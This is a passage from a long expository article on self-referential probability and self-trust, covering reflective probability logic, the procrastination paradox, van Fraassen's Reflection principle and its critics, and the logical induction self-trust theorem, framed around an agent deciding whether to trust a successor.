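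The same argument works for any threshold p greater than 0 and at most 1, and it always gives P(G) = p. The agent cannot be certain of this value. When p is 0.3, G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.3", so the agent gives that claim credence 0.3 and gives credence 0.7 to the claim that P(G) is 0.3 or more. Yet it is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower interval around 0.3. Someone reasoning from outside the agent's system can see that G is false, because P(G) is exactly 0.3.

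This is possible because the agent can be certain of each interval without being certain of all of them together. If P(G) lies within every positive distance of 0.3, it equals 0.3, and the agent assigns at most 0.7 credence to that equality. The rest of its credence goes to extensions of the theory in which P(G) is below 0.3 by a nonstandard amount, smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

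The reflection condition has a useful converse. If the agent gives any positive credence to "P(φ) is between a and b, endpoints included", then P(φ) is in that range. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the agent would be certain of that, leaving no credence for the range. So the agent can be wrong about its own credences only by less than any ordinary fraction. One co-author, replying to comments on the announcement, thought this a minor drawback. He compared it to programming, where he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers stored in a computer.

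The reflection condition alone does not settle every self-referential sentence. One example is a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) is above 1/2". Credence 1 in H satisfies the condition, because the agent is then certain that P(H) is above 1/2. Credence 0 also satisfies it, because the agent is then certain that P(H) is not above 1/2. H resembles Henkin's sentence, which PA proves because of Löb's theorem. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a probabilistic Löb's theorem that would decide sentences like H.

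### Existence without a recipe

The argument about G determines the value of only one sentence. The proof that an assignment can satisfy the condition for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to one another, uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

A graph for G alone illustrates the idea. The horizontal axis shows the agent's actual credence in G, and the vertical axis shows the credence it ought to have in G given what it knows about its actual credence. Below 0.3 it ought to have credence 1, and above 0.3 it ought to have credence 0. At exactly 0.3, any credence from 0 to 1 is acceptable, because the agent knows only that its actual credence is extremely close to 0.3. The graph therefore has a vertical segment at 0.3, which crosses the diagonal where the two credences are equal. Without that segment, the graph would jump over the diagonal.

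The full proof replaces the single credence with a list of credences, one for each sentence. For each coherent assignment P, consider the set of coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly, which means that Q is certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". The proof needs some P that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one if the space of assignments is compact and convex and the sets meet three conditions:

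- Each set has at least one member. One can interpret the symbol P as the actual function P, and let Q give 1 to whatever is true under that interpretation and 0 to everything else. This works because the base theory has no axioms about P that could conflict with the interpretation.
- Each set is convex, which means that a weighted average of two members is also a member. If two assignments are both certain of a statement, so is their average.
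- The sets survive limits. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a second sequence, each of whose members describes the corresponding member of the first, approaches Q. Then Q describes P. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, the values in the first sequence are eventually between a and b too, so the second sequence is eventually certain of this, and so is its limit.

The inequalities are strict because of the last condition. If P(φ) could equal a, the sequence could approach a from below without entering the interval, and the argument would fail.

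Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and no algorithm could compute a coherent assignment even without the reflection condition. Suppose a program could calculate P(φ) to any accuracy for every φ. We could then run it on any φ until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. Since statements that PA proves have credence 1 and statements that it refutes have credence 0, this would separate the provable from the refutable, which logicians have shown no algorithm can do.

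*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post about joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows how far beyond ordinary computation one has to go. It constructs a coherent assignment of probabilities that satisfies the reflection condition for its own definition. A program could compute this assignment if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop.

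The main difficulty is that the base theory might prove something about the defined assignment that rules out the fixed point. To prevent this, the definition first searches for a proof that the assignment will not behave in some particular way on finitely many sentences. If the search finds such a proof, the assignment behaves in that way. A consistent theory therefore has no such proofs, and the definition then computes a fixed point. But a theory that can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour also can't prove much about the assignment that would be useful to an agent. A comment on the post suggested that this might not matter, since the agent could learn about its credences by observing them.

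### What the parent can now approve

Suppose the agent with the registers has a coherent, reflective assignment P over PA. It considers a successor with the same P that will write m and n only if P(Good(m, n)) is above 0.99. Jessica Taylor, who worked on the problem with Christiano and Fallenstein, reported that a reflective assignment can also be certain that it is coherent. If coherence includes giving credence 1 to every theorem of PA, then a coherent assignment gives Good(m, n) credence 0 for every wrong pair, because PA refutes it. The agent can follow this argument for all m and n together, so it is certain that the successor will not write a wrong pair.

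The parent is also certain that PA is consistent, since no assignment over an inconsistent PA could be coherent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to systems whose theorems a program can list, and no program can list the statements to which P gives credence 1.

The same reasoning covers claims such as "this program never crashes". If the program does crash, PA can prove it by a step-by-step record of the run, so a coherent assignment gives the claim credence 0. Any such claim with positive credence is therefore true. No physical agent can have this guarantee, because a coherent assignment already takes account of every counterexample that any computation would ever find. Most of the parent's confidence comes from coherence rather than from reflection, and no computer can achieve coherence. Logical inductors are computable, but they become coherent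 only in the limit.

Even an ideal reflective assignment does not ensure sensible choices. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.1" and an agent with two options. Option A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always yields 5. Since P(G) is 0.1, A should be worth 9. But some reflective assignments give credence 0 to the agent's choosing A. Reflection does not constrain what the agent believes would be true if it took an action to which it gives credence 0, so it may believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. It then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it expected.

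### Credence zero in one's own reliability

An agent with a reflective assignment has accurate beliefs about each of its credences, but this does not imply that it believes the general statement that all these beliefs are accurate. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and that, for every φ and all a and b, if P(φ) lies between a and b, then P gives credence 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between a and b. Taylor proved that a coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection condition must give R credence 0.

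A short argument for this uses the sentence G with a threshold of 1, so that G is equivalent to "P(G) is below 1":

1. By the earlier argument, P(G) = 1.
2. The agent can carry out the same argument on the assumption that R is true. If P(G) were below 1, P would be certain of it, so P(G) would be 1. Hence R implies that P(G) = 1.
3. If P(G) = 1, then G is false. So R implies "not G".
4. Since P(G) = 1, the agent gives "not G" credence 0. It can't give R more credence than something R implies, so P(R) = 0.

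Taylor's result rules out any positive credence in the combination of coherence and reflection, but not certainty about coherence alone. Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein had been considering a plan in which the agent would start with a small positive credence in its own reflection principle and update on it repeatedly. The plan fails because the agent's credence would have to start at 0, and it would stay at 0 after any observation to which the agent had given positive credence.

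An assignment can be certain of R if it is not in fact reflective. By steps 2 and 3, it is then certain that P(G) = 1 and that G is false, so its actual credence in G is 0. Its belief about its own credence in G is as wrong as possible, yet it is certain that its beliefs about its credences are accurate.

Weakening what the agent believes about itself can remove the conflict. Suppose an agent's credence in φ is 0.5, and it gives credence 0.5 to "my credence in φ is 0.4" and 0.5 to "my credence in φ is 0.6". It does not know its own credence, but its average estimate is right. A proof from December 2015, unchecked when it was posted, constructs an assignment whose estimates of its own expectations are all correct on average. The assignment also gives probability 1 to the statement that they are.

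This proof also applies Kakutani's theorem, but it requires an assignment to give the principle more credence the closer the assignment it describes comes to satisfying the principle. At the fixed point, the assignment satisfies the principle and therefore gives it credence 1. This works for averages because one can mix an assignment that gives credence to the principle with another whose errors cancel the difference. It fails for the original reflection condition because an exact description of an unreflective assignment must give credence 0 to that assignment's being reflective.

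Taylor's theorem therefore implies that a reflective agent cannot believe, even slightly, that it is coherent and knows all its credences to within every margin. The theorem still allows an agent to believe that its self-knowledge is unbiased.

### The button again

Fallenstein showed that Christiano's logic does not escape the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless sequence may press a button or leave it to a later agent. Suppose that all the agents share a coherent, reflective assignment P, and that each presses the button exactly when its credence that a later agent will press it is below 1.

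Suppose agent 0 has credence below 1 that anyone after it will press. Agent 1 must then have credence below 1 that anyone after *it* will press, because a press after agent 1 is also a press after agent 0. So agent 1 will press. By the reflection condition, P assigns probability 1 to agent 1's credence being below 1, and hence to agent 1 pressing. But then agent 0 should have been certain that a later agent would press, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument applies to every other agent, so each is certain that a later agent will press the button, and therefore none of them presses it.

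The agents are wrong about the button, but they have no false beliefs about credences beyond the tiny errors that reflection allows. Coherence, like the consistency of a proof system, excludes false claims that something *never* happens if a computation could refute them, but it does not exclude false claims that something *eventually* happens. Fallenstein's result therefore rules out treating credence 1 that a later agent will do a task as a reason to leave it undone.

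*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the same failure can occur among agents that consult reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle. An agent that is certain someone else will press the button may either press it or wait, so all the agents may wait, though they don't have to.

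The post reports Fallenstein's suggestion that the agents' goals should be continuous, so that what happens late enough makes little difference. If a press loses half its value with each step, a press at step 50 is worth almost nothing, and certainty that someone will eventually press no longer justifies waiting. But some goals do not seem to be continuous. One commenter asked whether a flourishing civilisation could last long enough before dying out that the result would be almost as good as if it had lasted forever.

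### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to self-trust, but it also allows two copies of a proof-seeking program to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the theorem fails for credences, reasoners with credences seem to lose that result. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a 2023 post, proposed a replacement based on Payor's lemma.

Let C be the statement that every member of a group of programs will cooperate, and let □ now mean "credence is above a threshold c", where c is a number below 1. Suppose each program cooperates if it is confident, in this sense, that confidence in C would bring about C. In symbols, the system proves □(□C → C) → C. The argument then runs as follows:

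1. C → (□C → C), because a conditional follows from its conclusion.
2. □C → □(□C → C), because a statement has at least as much credence as anything that provably implies it.
3. □C → C, from line 2 and the programs' rule.
4. □(□C → C), by necessitation from line 3.
5. C, from line 4 and the programs' rule.

In Löb's argument, distribution combines two uncertain premises, and their uncertainties add up. Line 2 of the present argument has only one uncertain premise, so the threshold stays the same. This argument also doesn't use inner necessitation, the step where the probabilistic version of Löb's proof fails.

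The argument does require the system to know that its credences obey the rules behind lines 2 and 4. An assignment that gives every statement credence 1 obeys both rules but is useless. The post leaves open whether the rules remain consistent once the system also knows that contradictions have credence 0 and that probabilities add up in the usual way. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, from later in 2023, claimed that Christiano's logic supports the argument, but a note added to it afterwards calls its framing somewhat confused.

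*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) relates both results to self-trust. It calls a belief reliable when holding the belief implies that it is true, and defines trust as believing that a belief is reliable. By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts its belief in a statement already believes the statement. Payor's lemma requires a proof that trust in the statement would make the statement true. Cooperation can meet this requirement because the programs act on their trust.

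### Does rationality require coherence?

Christiano and his colleagues kept coherence and gave up exact self-knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality may sometimes require keeping self-knowledge and giving up coherence. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in G is below 1/2". A coherent agent that knew its exact credence in G would contradict itself, as before, so an agent with perfect introspection has to be incoherent.

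Caie also argued from accuracy. A common way to score a credence is to square its distance from the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A coherent agent does best by giving credence 1/2 to both G and "not G". G is then false, and the total score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. An incoherent agent with credence 1/2 in G and 1 in "not G" scores only 1/4.

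The usual accuracy argument for coherence is that, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones get a better (lower) score whatever the facts are. For the agent with credences 1/2 and 1, the pair 1/4 and 3/4 scores 1/8 instead of 1/4 if G is false, and 9/8 instead of 5/4 if G is true. But G is false only because the agent's credence in it is not below 1/2. If the agent moved to 1/4, G would become true and the agent's score would worsen from 1/4 to 9/8. Caie concluded that an agent should judge credences by how accurate they would be if it adopted them.

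Catrin Campbell-Moore replied that this standard has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, the agent with credence 1/2 in G can see that its credence is not below 1/2. To be as accurate as possible, it should give credence 0 to "my credence in G is below 1/2" while keeping credence 1/2 in G, although it knows that the two statements are equivalent. Campbell-Moore took such results as a reason to question the standard before abandoning coherence.

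The problem can also arise without artificial sentences. Campbell-Moore's dissertation, *Self-referential probability* (2016), connects such sentences to cases in which a person's confidence affects whether something happens. An examiner might be able to read a student's mind and pass her only if her credence that she will pass is no greater than 1/2. If she knows the rule and her exact credence, she can work out the result, but believing that result would change it.

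In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth to sentences about their own probability. The construction starts with a collection of possible worlds. Weights on these worlds represent the agent's credences, and the weights can differ depending on which world the agent is in. At the first stage, each statement that doesn't mention probability is true or false at each world. At the second, "the probability of rain is at least 0.6" becomes true at every world where the rainy worlds have a total weight of at least 0.6. Statements about the probability of that statement are settled at the third, and the process continues until no new statement is settled. Many sentences about their own probability remain unsettled, because their truth depends on themselves rather than on statements settled earlier.

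In their 2013 draft, Christiano and his colleagues objected to theories of truth that leave sentences undefined in this way. They argued that, for anyone interested in self-reference, such theories leave too many important properties undefined, including ones that are not paradoxical. Their own logic assigns every sentence a probability, but the agent cannot use G's probability to work out whether G is true, because it does not know that probability exactly. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) instead starts from axioms for rational credence as a relation between sentences and numbers. It keeps classical logic and examines which basic principles should govern credences about credences.

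Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement on a sentence like G, because the agent's credence in the sentence would be evidence about whether it is true. This avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the agent without a single probability to use in an expected-utility calculation when it has to bet on G, or choose a successor whose success depends on the agent's confidence in it.

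## Should a reasoner trust the beliefs it will hold later?

An agent that plans to think further, or to hand over to a successor, has to judge credences it does not hold yet. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, which he called Reflection. Write Cr₀ for a person's credences today and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. Then for every statement A and every number r:

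*Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r*

The vertical bar means "given that". If she supposes that her credence in rain will be 0.9 tomorrow, her credence today, under that supposition, should also be 0.9. She treats her later self as an expert. Her credence today should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

### Why the rule suits a careful reasoner

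Reflection holds for anyone who expects to update by conditionalization. Under this rule, when she learns only E, her new credence in A is her previous credence in A given E.

Suppose someone plans to read Saturday's weather forecast on Friday. She imagines 100 equally likely cases. In 50 of them the forecast is "wet", and it rains in 45 of those. In the other 50 the forecast is "dry", and it rains in 15. Before she reads the forecast, her credence in rain is 60/100, or 0.6. A wet forecast will raise it to 45/50, or 0.9, and a dry one will lower it to 15/50, or 0.3.

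Her credence on Friday will be 0.9 exactly when the forecast is wet. Supposing that she will have credence 0.9 therefore means supposing a wet forecast, and her credence in rain given a wet forecast is already 0.9. The same holds for 0.3. The average of her two possible later credences is 0.6, which is her credence today. The example works because her later credence carries the same information as the forecast, and it fails if she might misread the forecast or overreact to it.

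### The drug and the bookie

Van Fraassen argued that everyone should obey Reflection. In 1991 David Christensen described a case in which someone seems right to violate it. In his example, a drug called LSQ gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is certain that she will take LSQ is certain that she will soon have this credence. Reflection then requires her to have it now, before she has taken the drug.

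Van Fraassen's argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person's own credences lead her to accept and that together guarantee her a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the general form of the bets. Suppose the person thinks there is an even chance that she will take the drug, and has credence 0.01 that she can fly, whether or not she takes it. A bookie who knows no more than she does can offer her these bets:

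1. Today she sells the bookie, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. If she does not take the drug, they cancel the sale.
2. Also today, they bet 49 cents each on whether she will take the drug. She wins if she takes it.
3. Tomorrow, if she has taken the drug, she buys the ticket back for 99 cents.

Each bet is fair by the credences she has when she makes it. If she takes the drug, she loses 98 cents on the ticket and wins 49 cents on the second bet. If she does not, she loses only the 49 cents on the second bet. Either way, she ends up 49 cents worse off. In general, if she gives credence *d* to later having credence *r* in A, and her credence in A today, conditional on that, is *n*, the bookie can guarantee a profit of *d* times the difference between *r* and *n*.

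Philosophers use the same kind of argument to defend conditionalization, so they cannot simply ignore it. Christensen rejected all Dutch books whose bets take place at different times. He argued that a person who believes one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday has changed her mind, and that her beliefs on the two days need be no more consistent than those of two different people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody can plan or draw inferences over time unless her earlier and later beliefs fit together to some extent.

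### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs answers that a Dutch book can reveal either of two problems. Someone who believes both A and "not A" is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. Someone who believes *that she believes* both A and "not A" has a milder problem, which Briggs calls self-doubt. She is wrong about something, since either she doesn't hold both beliefs or one of them is false. But her belief about herself could well be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

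Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by taking the bets a person actually makes and checking whether they would lose money in every possible situation, including those in which she would have had different credences and refused them. If they would, she is incoherent. If they would lose only in situations where her credences would lead her to make them, she is self-doubting.

If the person in the example does not take the drug, she makes only the first two bets and loses 49 cents. If she takes it and cannot fly, those two bets earn her 50 cents, and she loses money overall only because the drug also persuades her to buy back the ticket. Her bets therefore show only that she correctly expects the drug to damage her judgement.

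By the same test, Briggs finds that a person who violates conditionalization is incoherent. This result depends on an assumption Briggs takes from David Lewis, that the person cannot be mistaken about her evidence. The assumption excludes situations in which she updates on E although E is false, and in some of those her bets could make money. The contrast between the two arguments is therefore less clear for a reasoner that sometimes misreads its evidence.

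It is often reasonable for a reasoner to doubt its later beliefs. William Talbott imagined a person eating spaghetti who knows she will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require her to adopt that future credence now, so she would have to be only 0.1 confident that she is eating spaghetti even though the plate is in front of her.

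In a harder case from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made an important discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, because she expects to respond correctly to true evidence. On this view, her case is like the forecast, where a person's credence today already takes account of what she might read on Friday.

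### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs replaces van Fraassen's rule with Qualified Reflection, which applies only to a person who is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Almost nobody is certain of this. For everyone else Briggs gives a second rule, Distorted Reflection:

*Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D*

D is how far the person expects *r* to exceed the credence that her later evidence will support. It is negative if she expects to be underconfident. In the LSQ case, D is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, so learning that she will be sure she can fly leaves her credence at 0.01.

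In an example from Patrick Maher, the correction is smaller. Your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly, so his report supports a credence of 0.95, and D is 0.05. Given that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads today should therefore be 0.95.

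The agent with the two registers can make the same correction. Suppose it expects its later self to have credence 0.99 in a successor when the evidence supports only 0.95. D is then 0.04, and the agent should treat the later 0.99 as 0.95. That is below the 0.98 needed to justify acting, so the agent should leave the registers alone.

Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability, so it always holds for a coherent agent, but it doesn't specify D. To calculate D, the agent has to know in which direction its later reasoning will go wrong, and by how much. This is hard for it to know about a successor smarter than itself.

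D can also be zero for a reason unrelated to trust. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a character called Rational Joe, who expects to overestimate the strength of his evidence as much as he underestimates it. He expects these errors to cancel, so he obeys Reflection. Briggs points out that a person could expect severe errors and still obey Reflection because she has no idea whether they will be overestimates or underestimates.

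### Weaker rules, and a paradox for them

Philosophers have proposed similar rules about what it is rational to believe now. The simplest, which Christensen named Rational Reflection, is that one's credence in A, given that the rational credence in A is *r*, should be *r*. Adam Elga noticed that this can't be right for someone who is unsure which credences are rational, because learning which they are gives her new information.

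Suppose a reasoner's evidence leaves her unsure which of two sets of credences is the rational one, and let A be the statement "the first set is the rational one". The first set gives A a credence of 0.7, and the second gives it 0.2. If she learns that the rational credence in A was 0.7, she can work out that the first set is the rational one, which means A is true. Her credence in A should then rise to 1, but Rational Reflection would keep it at 0.7.

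Under Elga's replacement, she uses the credence that the first set gives to A *given that the first set is the rational one*, which is 1. In 2020, Kevin Dorst proposed a different rule, called Simple Trust. It requires only that her credence in A be at least *r*, given that the rational credence in A is at least *r*. In the example, her credence has to be at least 0.7, and a credence of 1 satisfies this.

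Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a principle weaker than any of these rules. It says that it is never rational to give positive credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Simple Trust implies this principle, and so does Elga's rule if there are at most countably many candidates for the rational credences. The principle is also plausible in its own right, since it would be odd to think that it might be raining but that the rational credence in rain is zero.

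Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0":

1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that sentence is equivalent to L, so the whole sentence is equivalent to "L and L", which is equivalent to L. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
3. This is what L states, so we have proved L.
4. It can't be rational to have credence 0 in something we have proved, so the rational credence in L is not 0. This contradicts line 2.

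The argument does not use proof by contradiction or reasoning by cases, which many logicians blame for the ordinary liar paradox. It relies on little more than the equivalence of "L and L" with L. Schechter considers five responses and finds a drawback in each. One could reject the principle, but it is so weak that rejecting it would mean giving up hope of any general rule that ties a person's credences to what she thinks is rational. One could deny that L has a rational credence, or arrange credences in levels so that none of them covers sentences about its own level. One could also accept the contradiction, or deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L.

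### Changing one's mind by thinking

All these rules assume that credences obey the laws of probability, and only a reasoner who knows every logical truth can have such credences. If A implies B, for example, the laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement then implies this, including 1 + 1 = 2, because it is a mathematical truth. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

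Such a reasoner changes its credences only when it makes new observations, as it did with the forecast. Conditionalization can't describe someone who becomes surer of a digit by computing it, because the result already had credence 1. But an agent that decides to think for longer, or builds a successor to think for it, hopes to change its credences through such computation.

To be safe from every Dutch book, a reasoner would also have to know all of logic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that a bookie who knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can win money without risk. Its solution is to protect the reasoner only against bookies with limited computing power, and to let it lose some money while it learns.

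### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. On each day *n*, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover outputs a growing list of theorems of a system such as PA.

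Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The theorems published so far rule out some ways of assigning true or false to statements, and each remaining way gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount while the highest grows without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

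For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover publishes the statement on day 100. The trader has risked about $50 by then. From then on it gains 50 cents with every purchase, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody proves. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, and shares in A cost 20 cents while shares in B cost 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the theorem prover publishes "A or B", these 20 shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining valuation. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this trade without limit.

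"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm considers more of the possible efficient traders, holds each to a budget, and merges their orders into those of a single trader. It merges them so that if any efficient trader exploited the market, the merged trader would too. On day n, it then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's orders, whichever statements turn out to be true. The gains over all days add up to at most $1, so the merged trader doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

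Suitable prices exist because traders' orders must change smoothly with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some list of prices stays the same when we raise the price of whatever the merged trader wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one that is close enough.

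Without the smoothness requirement, the market could not settle on a price for a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit. A trader whose orders change smoothly with the price must stop buying at some price near 50 cents before it starts selling, so the market can settle at that price.

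A logical inductor often becomes confident in a statement long before it is proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes longer and longer to run, and PA cannot prove the general pattern. On day *n*, the inductor sets a price for "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2". If this price stayed well below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying shares on those days and waiting for the program to finish. A logical inductor's prices rule this out, so the price must approach $1 as *n* grows, even if the computation for input *n* takes far longer than *n* days.

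### The self-trust theorem

If a logical inductor's price for a statement were predictably lower today than next month, a trader could buy shares today and sell them next month at a profit. Partly for this reason, the price approaches the inductor's current expectation of its own later price.

This is the market's version of the idea that today's credence is the average of tomorrow's possible credences, and it isn't enough to justify trust. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner with credence 0.5 in φ that expects its later self to find out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. The later credence will be 1 if φ is false and 0 if φ is true. Its average is 0.5, which matches the current credence, but relying on it would lead the reasoner to the wrong answer in both cases.

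The self-trust theorem rules this out. Take a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that an efficient program can write down, and let *m* be a day later than *n*. Then:

*Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ]*

The symbols have these meanings:

- Pₘ(φₙ) is the inductor's price for φₙ on the later day *m*. The choice of *m* must follow a rule that is not too hard to compute, such as "twice *n*".
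- *p* is a threshold between 0 and 1, such as 0.95. It may change from day to day.
- 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p) is a gradual test of whether the later price is above *p*. It equals 0 if the price is *p* or less, and 1 if the price is at least *p* + δ, where δ is a small positive number that may also change from day to day. Between those prices it rises in a straight line.
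- Eₙ is the value the inductor expects on day *n*, calculated from that day's prices.
- ≳ means that if the left side falls short of the right side, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Suppose *p* is 0.95, and on day *n* the inductor gives credence 0.3 to a later price comfortably above 0.95 and credence 0.7 to one below it. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The left side is the inductor's credence that the later price will be that high *and* φₙ is true, so this credence must be at least about 0.285. Dividing both sides by 0.3 gives the usual informal statement of the theorem: conditional on its later credence in φₙ being above *p*, the inductor's current credence in φₙ is at least about *p*, even if it currently thinks φₙ is unlikely.

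The later self that believes the opposite of the truth fails this condition. It is confident of φ only when φ is false, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475.

The informal statement is less secure when the reasoner is very unlikely to have high credence later. If the expected value of the test shrinks towards zero, both sides of the inequality do too, and a shortfall may be large relative to them even though it is also shrinking.

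The theorem covers the later prices of the same program. The inductor can treat its later self as an expert without first ruling out anything like LSQ, because by definition no drug, faulty memory cell or rewritten line of code can affect Pₘ. A physical agent, or one that plans to modify itself, has to consider all of these. The theorem does not establish how much an agent should trust a later self that runs different code.

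### Why the test has to be gradual

The theorem would be false with a sharp test. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "my price on day *m* is below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that this price will be 0.5 or more, it can work out that χ is false, so its credence in χ should be close to 0, but the sharp version of the theorem would require a credence of at least about 0.5.

The inductor is right here, and a sharp rule of trust would make its reasoning worse. If it knows the later price exactly, it knows something its later self can't use, because any adjustment the later self made would change that price. The market prices χ so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 the price will fall on.

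The gradual test doesn't clearly separate prices just below 0.5 from prices just above it, either. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the later price will be either 0.4999 or 0.5001. With a threshold of 0.49, the test gives 0.99 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its value is almost no evidence about whether χ is true. The inductor's credence in χ stays at about 0.5, which is above 0.49, as the theorem requires. With a threshold of 0.5, the test gives 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Both sides of the theorem's inequality are then close to zero, so the inequality puts almost no constraint on the inductor's credence in χ.

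The self-trust theorem resembles Simple Trust, but it uses later credence instead of rational credence and a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Schechter's paradox depends on a sharp condition, that a credence is exactly 0. A logical inductor trusts its later prices only to the limited precision with which it can detect them, so the theorem gives it no rule for exact values. The theorem shows that a useful form of self-trust doesn't need a sharp condition, though it doesn't solve Schechter's paradox, which concerns ideally rational credence.

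### What the inductor believes about consistency

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor over PA learns to trust PA's proofs up to any length that a computable function can specify. For any such function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day *n* that no PA proof of *f(n)* or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction approaches 1 as *n* increases.

A reasoner could achieve this by assuming that every system is consistent until someone finds a contradiction, but a logical inductor does better. If an efficient program lists inconsistent systems, the inductor learns to distrust them soon after they appear on the list, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find. It also learns to trust consistent systems stronger than its own. For example, an inductor over PA comes to believe that the set theory ZFC has no contradiction of up to *f(n)* symbols, provided that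 ZFC is consistent.

This would help the parent with the registers. A successor that accepts only proofs up to some length can write a wrong pair only if its system contains a proof of a contradiction not much longer than that limit. A logical inductor can have high credence, without a proof, that no such contradiction exists, so it doesn't need to give its successor a weaker system than its own.

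By contrast, the inductor's credence in the unrestricted statement "PA is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, which needn't be high. The same is true of any statement that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose the price of such a statement fell towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its shares could be worth any amount, because PA never refutes the statement. The same argument applied to the statement's negation keeps the price from rising to $1.

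Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the theorem prover never produces evidence against the nonstandard numbers that could encode a contradiction, so the inductor never rules them out. Unlike the uncomputable probability assignments of Christiano and colleagues, the inductor can reach certainty only about proofs of bounded length.

### When do the guarantees begin?

Each of these guarantees describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. A logical inductor may set absurd prices for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changed all its prices on day 23 to zero, the result would still be a logical inductor. The definition therefore doesn't constrain what the reasoner believes on any particular day.

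This matters to an agent with a single decision to make. The parent with the registers needs well-founded credence above 0.98 in its successor on the day it acts. The self-trust theorem concerns an endless sequence of statements and guarantees only that the errors eventually shrink, not that they will be small by the time the agent has to choose.

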